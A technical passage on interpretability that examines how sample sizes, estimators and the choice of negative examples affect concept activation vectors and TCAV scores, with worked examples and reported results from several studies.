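The dissertation that introduced the difference of means as a CAV also contains some of the earliest measurements of this variation. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested stripes for the class "zebra" in Inception V3. Martin collected 50 striped pictures and trained each CAV on a random 34 of them. Ten negative sets, each combined with ten random splits into training and test pictures, gave 100 TCAV scores for each method. The table shows their averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

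| Method | Pictures in each negative set | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 50 | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Average of 100 SVMs | 50 | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of means | 50 | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means | 500 | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

With a single SVM in the later layer, a user could easily get a score of 0.2 in one run and 0.75 in the next. Part of this variation comes from the training routine, which uses random numbers and can produce different CAVs from the same pictures. Averaging 100 SVMs trained with different random seeds removes most of the variation due to training. Martin found that the remaining variation came much more from the choice of negative set than from the split. *E-TCAV* also found lower variance with the difference of means than with an SVM, in tests on four network designs and five datasets.

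We can use these figures to calculate how many runs to average. If single runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $s$ independent runs has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$. To reduce the average's standard deviation to 0.02 in the later layer, a user would need about 200 runs with the single SVM, 18 with the difference of means and 50 negatives, and 4 or 5 with 500 negatives. Changing the estimator therefore saves far more work than fine-tuning the number of runs.

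Using ten times as many negatives only halved the standard deviation in the later layer, so the variance fell to a quarter rather than a tenth. In the middle layer the variance hardly fell at all, and Martin suspected that some of it was irreducible. One reason is that the random splits also changed which striped pictures went into the CAV, and extra negatives cannot compensate for that. Another is the way the TCAV score counts signs.

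### What more negatives achieve

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly a CAV settles when the user keeps the positives fixed and adds random negatives. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on long weight vectors. If $\mathbf{v}_N$ is the CAV computed with $N$ negatives and $\mathbf{v}_\infty$ is the vector it approaches, then for large $N$

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\mathbf{v}_N - \mathbf{v}_\infty) \;\text{ is approximately normal with mean 0 and a fixed covariance } \Sigma.$$

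A CAV's variability here means the sum of the variances of its entries. By the theorem, this sum falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of negatives, so using ten times as many negatives reduces the variance to a tenth. For the difference of means, this happens because only the average of the negatives changes from run to run, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$.

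The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Random activations surround the average positive activation, so that some lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term falls at the right rate as negatives come to outnumber positives.
- The weight vector approaches a fixed limit.
- Extremely large activations are rare.

The theorem relies heavily on the third assumption, that the CAV settles as examples are added. Given that assumption, the theorem gives the speed at which it settles. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions on their data and consider them mild.

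The experiments tested the prediction on image, table and text data, and on models that combine images with text. The table data came from a census, with "male" and "female" as concepts for a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For text, the concepts were lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, and the models judged film reviews. In each experiment, $N$ increased from 10 to 300, with 50 CAVs computed at each size, and the whole procedure was repeated ten times.

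They report a decline of roughly 1/*N* in every setting, but the curves they fitted show large differences between estimators. In one layer of ResNet50, with texture concepts, the fits were:

| Estimator | Fitted variance | At *N* = 10 | At *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

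Using thirty times as many negative examples reduced the variance by 95% for the difference of means but by only 37% for the SVM. The constant in the SVM's curve is the variance that remains however many negatives are used. The randomness that Martin found in SVM training would produce this remaining variance, although Wenkmann and Garreau did not identify its cause.

Wenkmann and Garreau first recommend computing the difference of means with as many negatives as is practical when a user needs a stable CAV, for example to train a network to ignore a concept or to steer its behaviour. The computing time for this method grows in proportion to *N*, whereas for the curved concept regions described earlier it grows with the square of *N*. The exact numbers depend on the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating for each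 new network.

A very large negative set makes CAV accuracy harder to interpret. With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives, a classifier that labels every example negative is right 99% of the time.

### Why the score can stay unstable

Concept sensitivities converge at the same rate as the CAV, but the TCAV score may not, because it counts only their signs. Suppose that, in a set of 100 zebra pictures, stripes clearly raise the zebra logit in 60 and clearly lower it in 20, and the true sensitivity is zero in the other 20. However accurate the CAV becomes, its remaining error will make the estimates for those last 20 slightly positive or slightly negative, so the score could fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

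They also tend to move together because they all depend on the same CAV. If their gradients are alike, the score will be 0.8 in about half of the runs and 0.6 in the others. Its standard deviation is then 0.1, whereas 20 independent coin flips would give only 0.02. The extreme case is a network's last layer, where all the pictures switch together and the score can jump between 0 and 1.

Wenkmann and Garreau observed in many of their experiments that the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off. In one layer of the language model BERT, with logistic regression, the fitted curve levelled off at a standard deviation of 0.15.

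However, a true plateau requires sensitivities of exactly zero. If a picture's true sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign will settle once the error in the CAV is smaller still. When a class's sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, each increase in *N* leaves fewer pictures with unsettled signs. Some of the plateaus between 10 and 300 negatives may therefore be slow declines. The floor also depends on the estimator. In the same BERT layer, the difference of means had practically no floor and gave a standard deviation of 0.04 at 300 negatives.

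Martin counted only sensitivities above a threshold, so that tiny positive ones would not count as evidence. Without the threshold, pictures of pure noise received the same score for stripes as pictures of zebras in the last layer tested. A threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the noise pictures from the count and kept the zebras. Martin suggests taking CAVs that separate two random sets and setting the threshold at the average sensitivity along them plus two standard deviations, though sensitivities close to the threshold can still cross it.

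### Several CAVs or one?

For users who want a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau's second recommendation is to average several runs, each with a modest number of negatives. They divided 2,000 random examples among different numbers of runs, and the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs rose. If the variance of a single score no longer depends much on *N*, averaging $s$ scores divides the variance by $s$, while putting all 2,000 examples into one CAV reduces it little. Doubling the number of runs multiplied computing time by about 1.5 in their experiments.

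Schnoor and colleagues disagree with this use of the budget. Splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier, and they argue that the better remedy is to change the score. Their method, α-TCAV, computes one CAV from all the examples and replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth function:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X_k}\Phi\bigl(\alpha\,S_k(\mathbf{x})\bigr)$$

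Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $u=0$, so a picture with a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the steepness. When $\alpha$ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary TCAV score. When it is close to zero, every picture contributes about 0.5.

Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the typical error in the estimated sensitivity when the user uses the whole budget on one CAV. If errors are normally distributed, the estimate will be positive with probability $\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.655$. The picture's vote is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.23.

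Suppose the user splits the examples into five batches and computes a CAV from each. A fifth of the data makes the standard error $\sqrt{5}$ times larger, so the true sensitivity is only 0.18 standard errors above zero. Each CAV gives a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi(0.18) = 0.57$, and the fraction of the five that are positive has a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 / 5, or 0.05. This fraction is much more stable, but part of that stability comes from pulling its expected value towards 0.5.

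Whether this is a good trade depends on how strong the effect is. Since the true sensitivity is positive, the ideal vote is 1, and the average squared distance from 1 takes both the pull and the variance into account. The last column below repeats the calculation for a stronger effect, at 2 standard errors:

| Method | Expected score | Variance | Squared error | Squared error, stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
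| One CAV, sign only | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Five CAVs, averaged | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One CAV, smoothed to match five | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| One CAV, smoothed to a probability | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Averaging works better than a single sign when the effect is weak and worse when it is strong. The last two rows use the two values of $\alpha$ that Schnoor and colleagues recommend. One value gives the same expected score as a given number of batches, and they prove that its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third smaller.

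The other value replaces the vote with a probability, $\Phi(S_k/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the standard error of the sensitivity $S_k$. If all values of the true sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the data. An estimate 1.2 standard errors above zero gives 0.88, and one 0.1 standard errors above zero gives 0.54. In the table, this method does about as well as the better of the two sign-based methods in each case.

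To use it, the user has to estimate $\tau$ separately for each picture. For the difference of means, this is easier than it sounds. With $\mathbf{g}$ as the picture's gradient,

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{z})}{n_P} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_N(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{z})}{n_N}.$$

The user takes the dot product of the gradient with each example's activation and computes the variance of these products within each set, which avoids building a covariance matrix with billions of entries. The estimate is still an approximation, and the proof that smoothing never increases the variance assumes that the true covariance is known.

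Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, using ten attributes and ten species. They trained the final part of the network three times from different random starts. For budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, they drew 250 sets of examples and applied every method to each set. The smoothed score designed to match five batches had the lowest variance and stayed close to the five-batch average. Ordinary TCAV with one CAV had the highest variance. With more examples, the variance of the CAV fell at about the predicted rate of 1/*N*. The variance of the class scores also fell for every method, but more slowly.

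They judged accuracy by comparing the votes with the signs from a reference CAV computed from separate pictures. The version that gives probabilities did best when this reference was the plain difference between all pictures with an attribute and all those without it. But an attribute can be much more common in some species than in others, so this difference partly reflects species. When they instead compared pictures within each species and averaged the results, the more cautious version that matches five batches was generally more reliable.

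Both papers find that the CAV settles at a rate of about 1/*N*, that a single sign-based score can remain unstable near zero, and that averaging several scores makes the result more stable. But Wenkmann and Garreau considered only scores that count signs and judged them by their variance, which makes splitting the budget the right choice. Schnoor and colleagues also considered another kind of score and how far the expected result moves towards 0.5.

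Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the random examples and use every positive in every run, whereas the proof by Schnoor and colleagues for the difference of means applies when the user divides both the positives and the random examples. With 50 positives, that would leave ten for each of five CAVs, far fewer than each CAV gets in ordinary TCAV. The result from Schnoor and colleagues is therefore a weaker objection to the usual practice than it first appears.

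The choice between smoothed and sign-based scores matters little for ranking concepts. In the bird test, each smoothed score ranked the concepts almost exactly as its sign-based counterpart did. Smoothing is more useful for reporting a single number for a concept whose effect may be close to neutral.

### How many positives?

Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem assumes a given set of positive examples, so it cannot be used to work out how many a user needs. In an appendix, they kept the procedure for choosing negatives fixed and varied the number of positives. With more positives, the CAV and the concept sensitivities became more stable for images, tables, text and the image-text model CLIP. The TCAV scores stabilized less smoothly, again because some pictures had sensitivities near zero. They do not derive a minimum number of positives.

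The difference of means gives a clearer picture, because its total variance is the sum of a part from each set:

$$\frac{V_P}{n_P}+\frac{V_N}{n_N}$$

Here $V_P$ and $V_N$ are the total variances of single activations in the two groups. If they are equal, the variance changes as follows, with everything expressed as a share of the total for 30 positives and 30 negatives:

| Positives | Negatives | Total variance | Part due to the negatives |
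|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 300 | 55% | 5% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 300 | 30% | 5% |

Adding 30 positives and 30 negatives reduces the variance slightly more than adding 2,970 negatives alone. A user who redraws only the negatives sees only the variance in the last column. With 30 positives and 3,000 negatives, that user's runs would agree almost perfectly, although half of the original variance would remain. The standard error $\tau$ includes the variance from both positives and negatives, which is an advantage of α-TCAV even for users who don't object to averaging.

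The positives contribute more when they are more varied. In one layer of Inception V3, Martin measured the average distance of activations from the centre of their group as 75 for stripes, 99 for grassland and 108 for random pictures. Variance grows with the square of distance, so a user would need roughly 1.7 times as many grassland pictures as striped ones to estimate the average activation equally well. For stripes, $V_P$ was only about half of $V_N$, so the table above somewhat overstates the positives' share for concepts like stripes.

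Martin also tested how few positive examples are enough for a useful CAV. Starting with 34 striped pictures, Martin removed 30 at random, computed a CAV from the remaining four, and repeated this 50 times. With the difference of means or logistic regression, the TCAV scores stayed in a fairly narrow range, and the lowest cosine similarity with the original CAV was about 0.75. For grassland, the lowest similarity was about 0.6. Martin concludes that as few as four examples can produce a meaningful CAV, but does not advise using so few.

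The comparison favored small sets because the four pictures were among the 34 used for the original CAV, and both CAVs used the same negatives, so they shared much of their error. A CAV made from four new striped pictures and new negatives would probably have agreed less well with the original. A user who cannot find many positives may get better results by adding guidance from a written description, as LG-CAV does.

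### Errors that more examples do not remove

All these calculations concern random error. Suppose 80% of the striped pictures show animals, compared with 20% of the random ones. If stripes shift the average activation by $\mathbf{d}_{\text{stripes}}$ and animals shift it by $\mathbf{d}_{\text{animals}}$, and the two effects simply add up, then the difference of means approaches

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{stripes}} + (0.8-0.2)\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{animals}}$$

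as both sets grow. With thousands of pictures from the same source, the user would get a very precise estimate of this mixture. Wenkmann and Garreau give a similar warning about their own results: a larger set of positives can still represent the concept badly.

Random mistakes do much less harm. If a share $\beta$ of the positives are really random pictures, the expected difference of means is $(1-\beta)$ times the correct one, so it is shorter but has the same direction. When Martin added ten random pictures to the 34 striped ones, the difference of means kept nearly the same direction and gave similar TCAV scores. With 50 random pictures added, the scores moved closer to 0.51, the average for random CAVs in that layer, because noise affects the direction more when the signal is shorter. The difference of means was still more robust than the other estimators. A few wrong pictures in a search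 result are therefore less of a problem than a background that most of the correct ones share.

Adding one different picture can also have more effect than adding many similar ones. Most of Martin's striped pictures were textures that filled the frame, and an SVM trained on them classified only 44 of 150 zebra pictures as striped. After Martin added one zebra picture, with stripes only in the centre, and retrained the SVM, it classified 136 of the 150 as striped, and the TCAV score for "zebra" rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Adding more full-frame textures would probably not have had this effect. But the new picture showed a zebra as well as stripes, so the higher score may partly reflect other features of zebras. Such a large change from one picture also suggests that the SVM may be unreliable.

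In the bird test, a bias remained as random error shrank. Schnoor and colleagues compared the class scores with those from the reference CAV that balanced the species. For some of the smoothed methods, the error rose slightly as the budget grew from 40 to 400 examples. The CAVs became more precise, but they converged on a direction that mixed the attribute with the species that usually have it.

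## How does the choice of negatives change the result?

A CAV computed as a difference of means is the positives' average activation minus the negatives' average activation, so changing the negatives can alter it as much as changing the positives. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work largely overlooked its influence. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed both sets at once when they switched collections, and the usual significance test only redraws negatives of the same kind. The effect is easier to see when the positives stay fixed and only the kind of negative changes.

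### Five kinds of negative set

| Negative set | For stripes, it might contain | What the CAV describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Any pictures from the training data | How striped pictures differ from typical ones |
| Inputs labelled "absent" | Pictures that an annotator found to have no stripes | How striped pictures differ from unstriped ones |
| Other concepts of the same family | Dots and meshes | How stripes differ from other textures |
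| The opposite concept | Plain, evenly coloured surfaces | Where a picture lies between striped and plain |
| Matched inputs | The same pictures without the stripes | What stripes add when nothing else changes |

The negatives are usually random inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau, for example, draw them uniformly from the network's training set. Random inputs are easy to collect and the same pool can serve every concept, but some of them may contain the concept. If a share $\beta$ of the random pictures have stripes and these resemble the positives, the expected difference of means is shorter but keeps its direction, just as when random pictures are mixed in with the positives. The effect on CAV accuracy is more visible, because even a perfect stripe detector would find stripes in some of the negatives. With equally large sets, it would match the labels on only a share $1-\beta/2$ of the pictures.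 If half the random pictures had stripes, its accuracy would be 75%. Low accuracy against random negatives is therefore weaker evidence of a bad CAV than low accuracy against pictures labelled "absent". Using pictures labelled "absent" avoids this problem, but someone has to check every negative for the concept.

Using examples of related concepts as negatives gives a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, and comparing them directly allows finer distinctions. For stripes, they used dotted and meshed textures together as the negatives. Pfau and colleagues likewise compared each concept with all the others combined, using 100 to 300 examples per concept. *ConEx* (2026) also takes its negatives from other concepts and computes the difference of means.

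When the negative set represents an opposite concept, swapping the two sets only changes the sign of the CAV. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) defines abstract concepts for language models this way, using 20 sentences about the concept (such as deterministic algorithms) and 20 about a contrasting one (probabilistic algorithms). For simple nouns such as "trumpets", which has no obvious opposite, the paper instead subtracts the average activation for 50 baseline words, including "jackets" and "gondolas". The resulting vector describes how trumpets differ from a typical noun in the list.

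The result also depends on which opposite is chosen. Walker computed boundary vectors from each handwritten digit to the digit 0. The vectors from 7 and 9 were similar, but those from 6 and 7 were not. Walker suggests this is because turning a 6 into a 0 takes different changes from turning a 7 into a 0. A user who wants a single vector for 0 would have to say which other digits to compare it with.

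Negatives come closest to isolating the concept when they match the positive examples in every other respect. Pfau and colleagues describe the ideal as two copies of every image, one with the concept and one without, but they note that users generally cannot make such copies. An easier option is to match the two sets on whatever else is likely to influence the network. For example, if half of the striped images show zebras on grass, half of the negatives could show horses on grass.

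Even perfect pairs may not yield a single good direction. Pfau and colleagues altered the contrast or texture of pictures, recorded how the activation changed within each pair, and calculated how well one direction could reproduce all the changes. By their measure, the best direction captured 37% to 84% of the change for contrast, depending on the layer, and only 24% to 44% for textures. The rest varied from picture to picture, so no choice of negatives could have captured it in a single vector.

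### How indoor pictures can reverse the verdict

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to stripes and one that responds to outdoor scenes. The user's striped pictures mostly show animals outdoors, so their average activation is (1, 0.8). The user could take unstriped indoor photographs as negatives, which average (0, 0.1), or unstriped outdoor ones, which average (0, 0.8). The difference of means is then

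$$\begin{aligned}\text{indoor negatives:}\quad & (1, 0.8)-(0, 0.1) = (1, 0.7)\\ \text{outdoor negatives:}\quad & (1, 0.8)-(0, 0.8) = (1, 0).\end{aligned}$$

Now take the class "sofa", and suppose that its logit rises a little with stripes and falls more steeply with outdoor scenery, with a gradient of (0.2, −0.5). The concept sensitivities are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{indoor negatives:}\quad & 0.2\times 1 - 0.5\times 0.7 = -0.15\\ \text{outdoor negatives:}\quad & 0.2\times 1 - 0.5\times 0 = +0.2.\end{aligned}$$

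Scaling the CAVs to length one would change these numbers but not their signs. If the gradient is the same for every sofa picture, the TCAV score is 0 with indoor negatives and 1 with outdoor ones, even though the network and the striped pictures are the same. The outdoor negatives are better for studying the effect of stripes. With indoor negatives, the negative sensitivity is correct for a move from plain indoor scenes towards striped outdoor ones, but the user would probably report it as an effect of stripes.

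Choosing negatives by CAV accuracy would lead to the wrong set, the indoor pictures, because they differ from the positives in two ways and are therefore easier to tell apart from them. If both units have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best classifier is right 89% of the time with indoor negatives and 84% with outdoor ones. Retraining against fresh batches of indoor pictures wouldn't help either, since the positives would differ from every batch by the same shift towards the outdoors.

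For negatives that average $(0, y)$, the sensitivity is $0.5y - 0.2$, so its sign changes at an outdoor level of 0.4. A set of half indoor and half outdoor pictures averages (0, 0.45) and gives a sensitivity of 0.025. Small chance differences between such sets could easily change the sign. Negatives with even more outdoor scenery than the positives would overstate the effect of stripes. For example, the sensitivity is 0.3 at $y = 1$.

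In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues advise putting all the examples into a single CAV. That works well when the negatives are all of one kind, but pooling the indoor and outdoor pictures would give the nearly neutral 0.025 and hide that the two kinds give opposite answers.

### Relative CAVs always produce winners and losers

Relative CAVs solve part of this problem, because striped, dotted and meshed textures from the same source are likely to have similar backgrounds. But they also build a competition into the result. Suppose there are $k$ concepts with equally many examples each. Let $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i$ be the average activation for concept *i* and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ the average over all of them. Using all the other concepts as negatives gives

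$$\mathbf{v}_i = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar{\mathbf{z}}_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i-\bar{\mathbf{z}}\right).$$

These vectors add up to zero before the user scales them to length one, so a picture's sensitivities to the $k$ concepts, computed with the unscaled vectors, also add up to zero. If one sensitivity is positive, at least one other must be negative, whatever the network does.

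For example, suppose that all three textures raise the zebra logit compared with a plain surface:

| Concept | Sensitivity compared with plain surfaces | Sensitivity compared with the other two textures |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dots | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Meshes | 0.3 | −0.15 |

With relative CAVs, dots and meshes appear to lower the "zebra" score, when in fact they raise it, but by less than stripes do. Adding another concept can make stripes appear to lower the score too. If the user includes zigzags, which have a sensitivity of 1.5 compared with plain surfaces, the relative sensitivity to stripes falls from 0.3 to −0.1.

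The sum is exact only for the difference of means with sets of equal size, but a trained classifier has the same kind of task, since each concept serves as a negative for the others. Kim and colleagues appropriately describe their dumbbell result as showing that arms were more important to the class than the other concepts. A relative CAV cannot show whether a concept matters compared with its absence. A user who needs both comparisons can compute one CAV against related concepts and another against plain or matched pictures.

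The same arithmetic affects similarities between CAVs. Three equally distinct concepts will have relative CAVs with cosine similarities of −0.5 because the three vectors must sum to zero. A negative similarity between the relative CAVs for stripes and dots therefore isn't evidence that the network treats them as opposites.

### Why a shared negative set makes concepts look alike

Using the same negatives for several concepts has the reverse effect. Suppose two opposite concepts have average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the shared negatives average (0, 0), the two CAVs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a cosine similarity of −1. If the negatives instead average (0, −2), the CAVs are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and their cosine similarity is

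$$\frac{(1)(-1)+(2)(2)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

The concepts are as opposed as before, but both CAVs now include the same step of 2 away from the negatives. If the negatives are at a distance $h$ from the line between the concepts, the similarity is $(h^2-1)/(h^2+1)$. This is negative when $h$ is less than 1, positive when $h$ is more than 1, and approaches 1 as $h$ grows. Similarities between CAVs therefore depend on how unusual the negatives are, as well as on how the network represents the concepts.

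The difference of means offers an easy remedy. Subtracting one CAV from the other, before scaling them, cancels the shared negatives:

$$(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_N)-(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_2-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_N)=\bar{\mathbf{z}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_2.$$

In the example, the relative CAV for the two concepts is $(1, 2)-(-1, 2)=(2, 0)$. The user gets it without collecting or processing any more pictures.

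### Regular and irregular features in skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues found this kind of similarity in a medical setting. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it with a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. Many were in opposed pairs, such as regular and irregular streaks, with a third label for lesions without the feature. Nicolson and colleagues also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves, as possible distractions. They used 70 images per concept.

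With random negatives, the CAVs for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to lesions labelled "absent", which raised the accuracy to 60% to 75%. The CAVs for the three distractions reached 80% to 90%, perhaps because those concepts are simpler.

The new negatives also changed how similar the CAVs were to each other. The CAVs for opposed concepts were now often the most similar of all, although Nicolson and colleagues had expected them to be dissimilar. The CAV for regular vascular structures, a pattern of blood vessels, had zero or negative cosine similarity to every other CAV except the one for irregular vascular structures, where the similarity was 0.11. This effect disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the opposed concepts shared the same "absent" images.

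The two-unit example reproduces both results. Let regular vessels be at (1, 0), irregular ones at (−1, 0) and lesions without visible vessels at (0, −2), so that the second unit responds to vessels of any kind. With the "absent" lesions as negatives, the cosine similarity between the directions for regular and irregular vessels is 0.6. A random set with equal numbers of all three averages (0, −2/3), which lowers the similarity to −0.38. The similarity falls because random negatives include lesions with vessels, which cancels part of what the two concepts have in common.

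This suggests that the "absent" CAVs may correctly describe the comparison they were trained on. Regular and irregular vessels are both vessels, so a CAV that separates either from lesions without vessels should include the presence of vessels. It may therefore be a poor guide to whether the network responds to irregularity, which is what a doctor wants to know. Comparing irregular vessels directly with regular ones would address that question.

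The similarity could also come from chance features of the "absent" images. A user could test this by splitting those images in half and using a different half for each concept. Similarity due to chance features would then fall, while similarity due to the presence of vessels would remain. Lesions without vessels may also differ systematically in other ways, such as being paler, and similarity due to those differences would remain too.

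Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret the TCAV scores from either kind of negative, although the scores looked convincing. For many clinical concepts, the scores agreed across layers with either kind of negative, and irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. But the CAVs from random negatives were too inaccurate, and the similarities suggested that those from "absent" negatives did not represent the concepts in their labels. Agreement between two kinds of negative is therefore not enough to validate a score, even when the score also matches expert opinion.

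### How much room the negatives leave

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues treat a CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which examples the user happens to draw. For the difference of means, they derive its average and covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}]=\boldsymbol{\mu}_P-\boldsymbol{\mu}_N,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{v})=\frac{1}{n_P}\Sigma_P+\frac{1}{n_N}\Sigma_N.$$

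Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_P$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_N$ are the true averages of the kinds of input the user draws from, and $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_N$ are their covariance matrices. The number of negatives, $n_N$, appears only in the covariance, so even with a million indoor photographs, the user in the sofa example would get almost exactly (1, 0.7), and stripes would still appear to lower the class's score.

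The formula also shows why stability is a poor basis for choosing between kinds of negatives. Photographs of empty living rooms are more alike than random photographs, so their $\Sigma_N$ is smaller and CAVs from different batches are more similar. Choosing the most stable option therefore tends to favor a narrow set, which is more likely to differ from the positives in some consistent but irrelevant way.

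Schnoor and colleagues constructed a worst case to show how far an explanation could go wrong. For each of three classes, they chose a direction in which to push the concept sensitivities, then optimised a vector to shift the sensitivities of as many pictures as possible that way. In one layer of a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, two different sets of directions produced visibly different distributions of sensitivities. Someone with access to the network could therefore present a manipulated vector as a CAV and obtain misleading TCAV scores.

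The attack changes the vector directly, so it does not show that someone could get the same result by choosing believable negatives. Its success is also not very surprising, because in a layer with so many dimensions a classifier can separate even randomly labelled examples. The indoor photographs are a more realistic warning for honest users, because they reverse a conclusion without any optimisation. The attack still gives readers of someone else's results a reason to ask for the example sets and recompute the CAV.

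### Leaving the negatives out

A user might avoid the problem of choosing negatives by using none. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) did this for classifiers that detect abusive posts, in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They first trained linear classifiers in the usual way, but the choice of random texts affected the results so much that they were not reproducible. Averaging only the positive activations gave more stable results. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) presents this as a way to reduce the influence of random negatives.

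It does remove one source of random error, since $\Sigma_N/n_N$ drops out of the covariance. But an average of the positives alone is

$$\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \mathbf{0},$$

which is the difference of means for a negative set whose average activation is zero in every unit. The user has fixed the reference at the origin of the activation space, a point that may not resemble any real input.

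To see what this does to a score, let $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ be the average activation of ordinary inputs and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient for one input. The sensitivity then has two parts:

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P = \mathbf{g}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P-\bar{\mathbf{z}}) + \mathbf{g}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{z}}.$$

Only the part $\mathbf{g}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P-\bar{\mathbf{z}})$ depends on the concept. The other part is the same for every concept and can outweigh it. For example, if the shared part is −0.3 and two concepts contribute +0.2 and −0.2, their sensitivities are −0.1 and −0.5. Both are negative, although the concepts have opposite effects compared with ordinary inputs.

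The results of Nejadgholi and colleagues look much like this. They defined each concept with 100 texts and computed 1,000 CAVs for it, each the average of five randomly chosen texts. They then measured how often moving 2,000 random tweets along each CAV raised the logit for "abusive". The average scores for three of their five classifiers were:

| Classifier's training data | Random tweets as the "concept" | COVID-19 | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit anti-Asian abuse |
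|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| General Twitter posts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Tweets about East Asia | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The neutral score is 0.5, but Nejadgholi and colleagues expected the zeros for random tweets and took them to mean that an incoherent concept has no association with abuse. If they had subtracted the average of other random tweets, the scores for the random "concept" would have centred on 0.5. Unless the sensitivities were exactly zero, a score of 0.00 means that the average tweet points in a direction that lowers the "abusive" logit for practically every input, as would happen if $\mathbf{g}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ were large and negative.

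A concept has to overcome this offset before its score rises above zero, as explicit abuse clearly does. The zeros for implicit abuse in the two general classifiers are harder to interpret, because they could indicate no effect, a weak positive effect or a negative one. Nejadgholi and colleagues reintroduce a comparison set by testing each concept's scores against those of the random tweets. But they run this test after converting the sensitivities to scores, so if both scores are zero, it cannot detect a difference between the underlying sensitivities.

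The broad conclusion still has independent support. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments did much better on a collection of mostly explicit abuse than on one of mostly implicit abuse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 on the first and 0.27 on the second. Averaging positives can therefore reveal large differences between concepts, even if an individual score is misleading.

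The origin is also arbitrary in a stricter sense. An engineer could add 5 to a unit's output and make the next layer subtract 5, and the network would make the same predictions. Every difference of means would stay the same too, but the average of the positives would grow by 5 in that unit. If the gradient there is −0.2, the sensitivity computed from that average would fall by 1, which might well reverse its sign. Sensitivity is meant to measure what the network relies on, so it shouldn't change when the network's behaviour stays the same.

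In layers that replace negative values with zero, averaging only the positive examples also makes concepts look alike. The averages have no negative entries, so the cosine similarity between any two of them cannot be negative, even for opposite concepts.

In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) collected 200 short stories in each of the fantasy, science fiction and sport genres. For each genre, they averaged the activations in one layer of the language model GPT-2 XL and listed the words that best matched the average. The top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average activation for a sample of general text, the lists included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" and "humankind" for science fiction, and "victorious"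 and "cheering" for sport.

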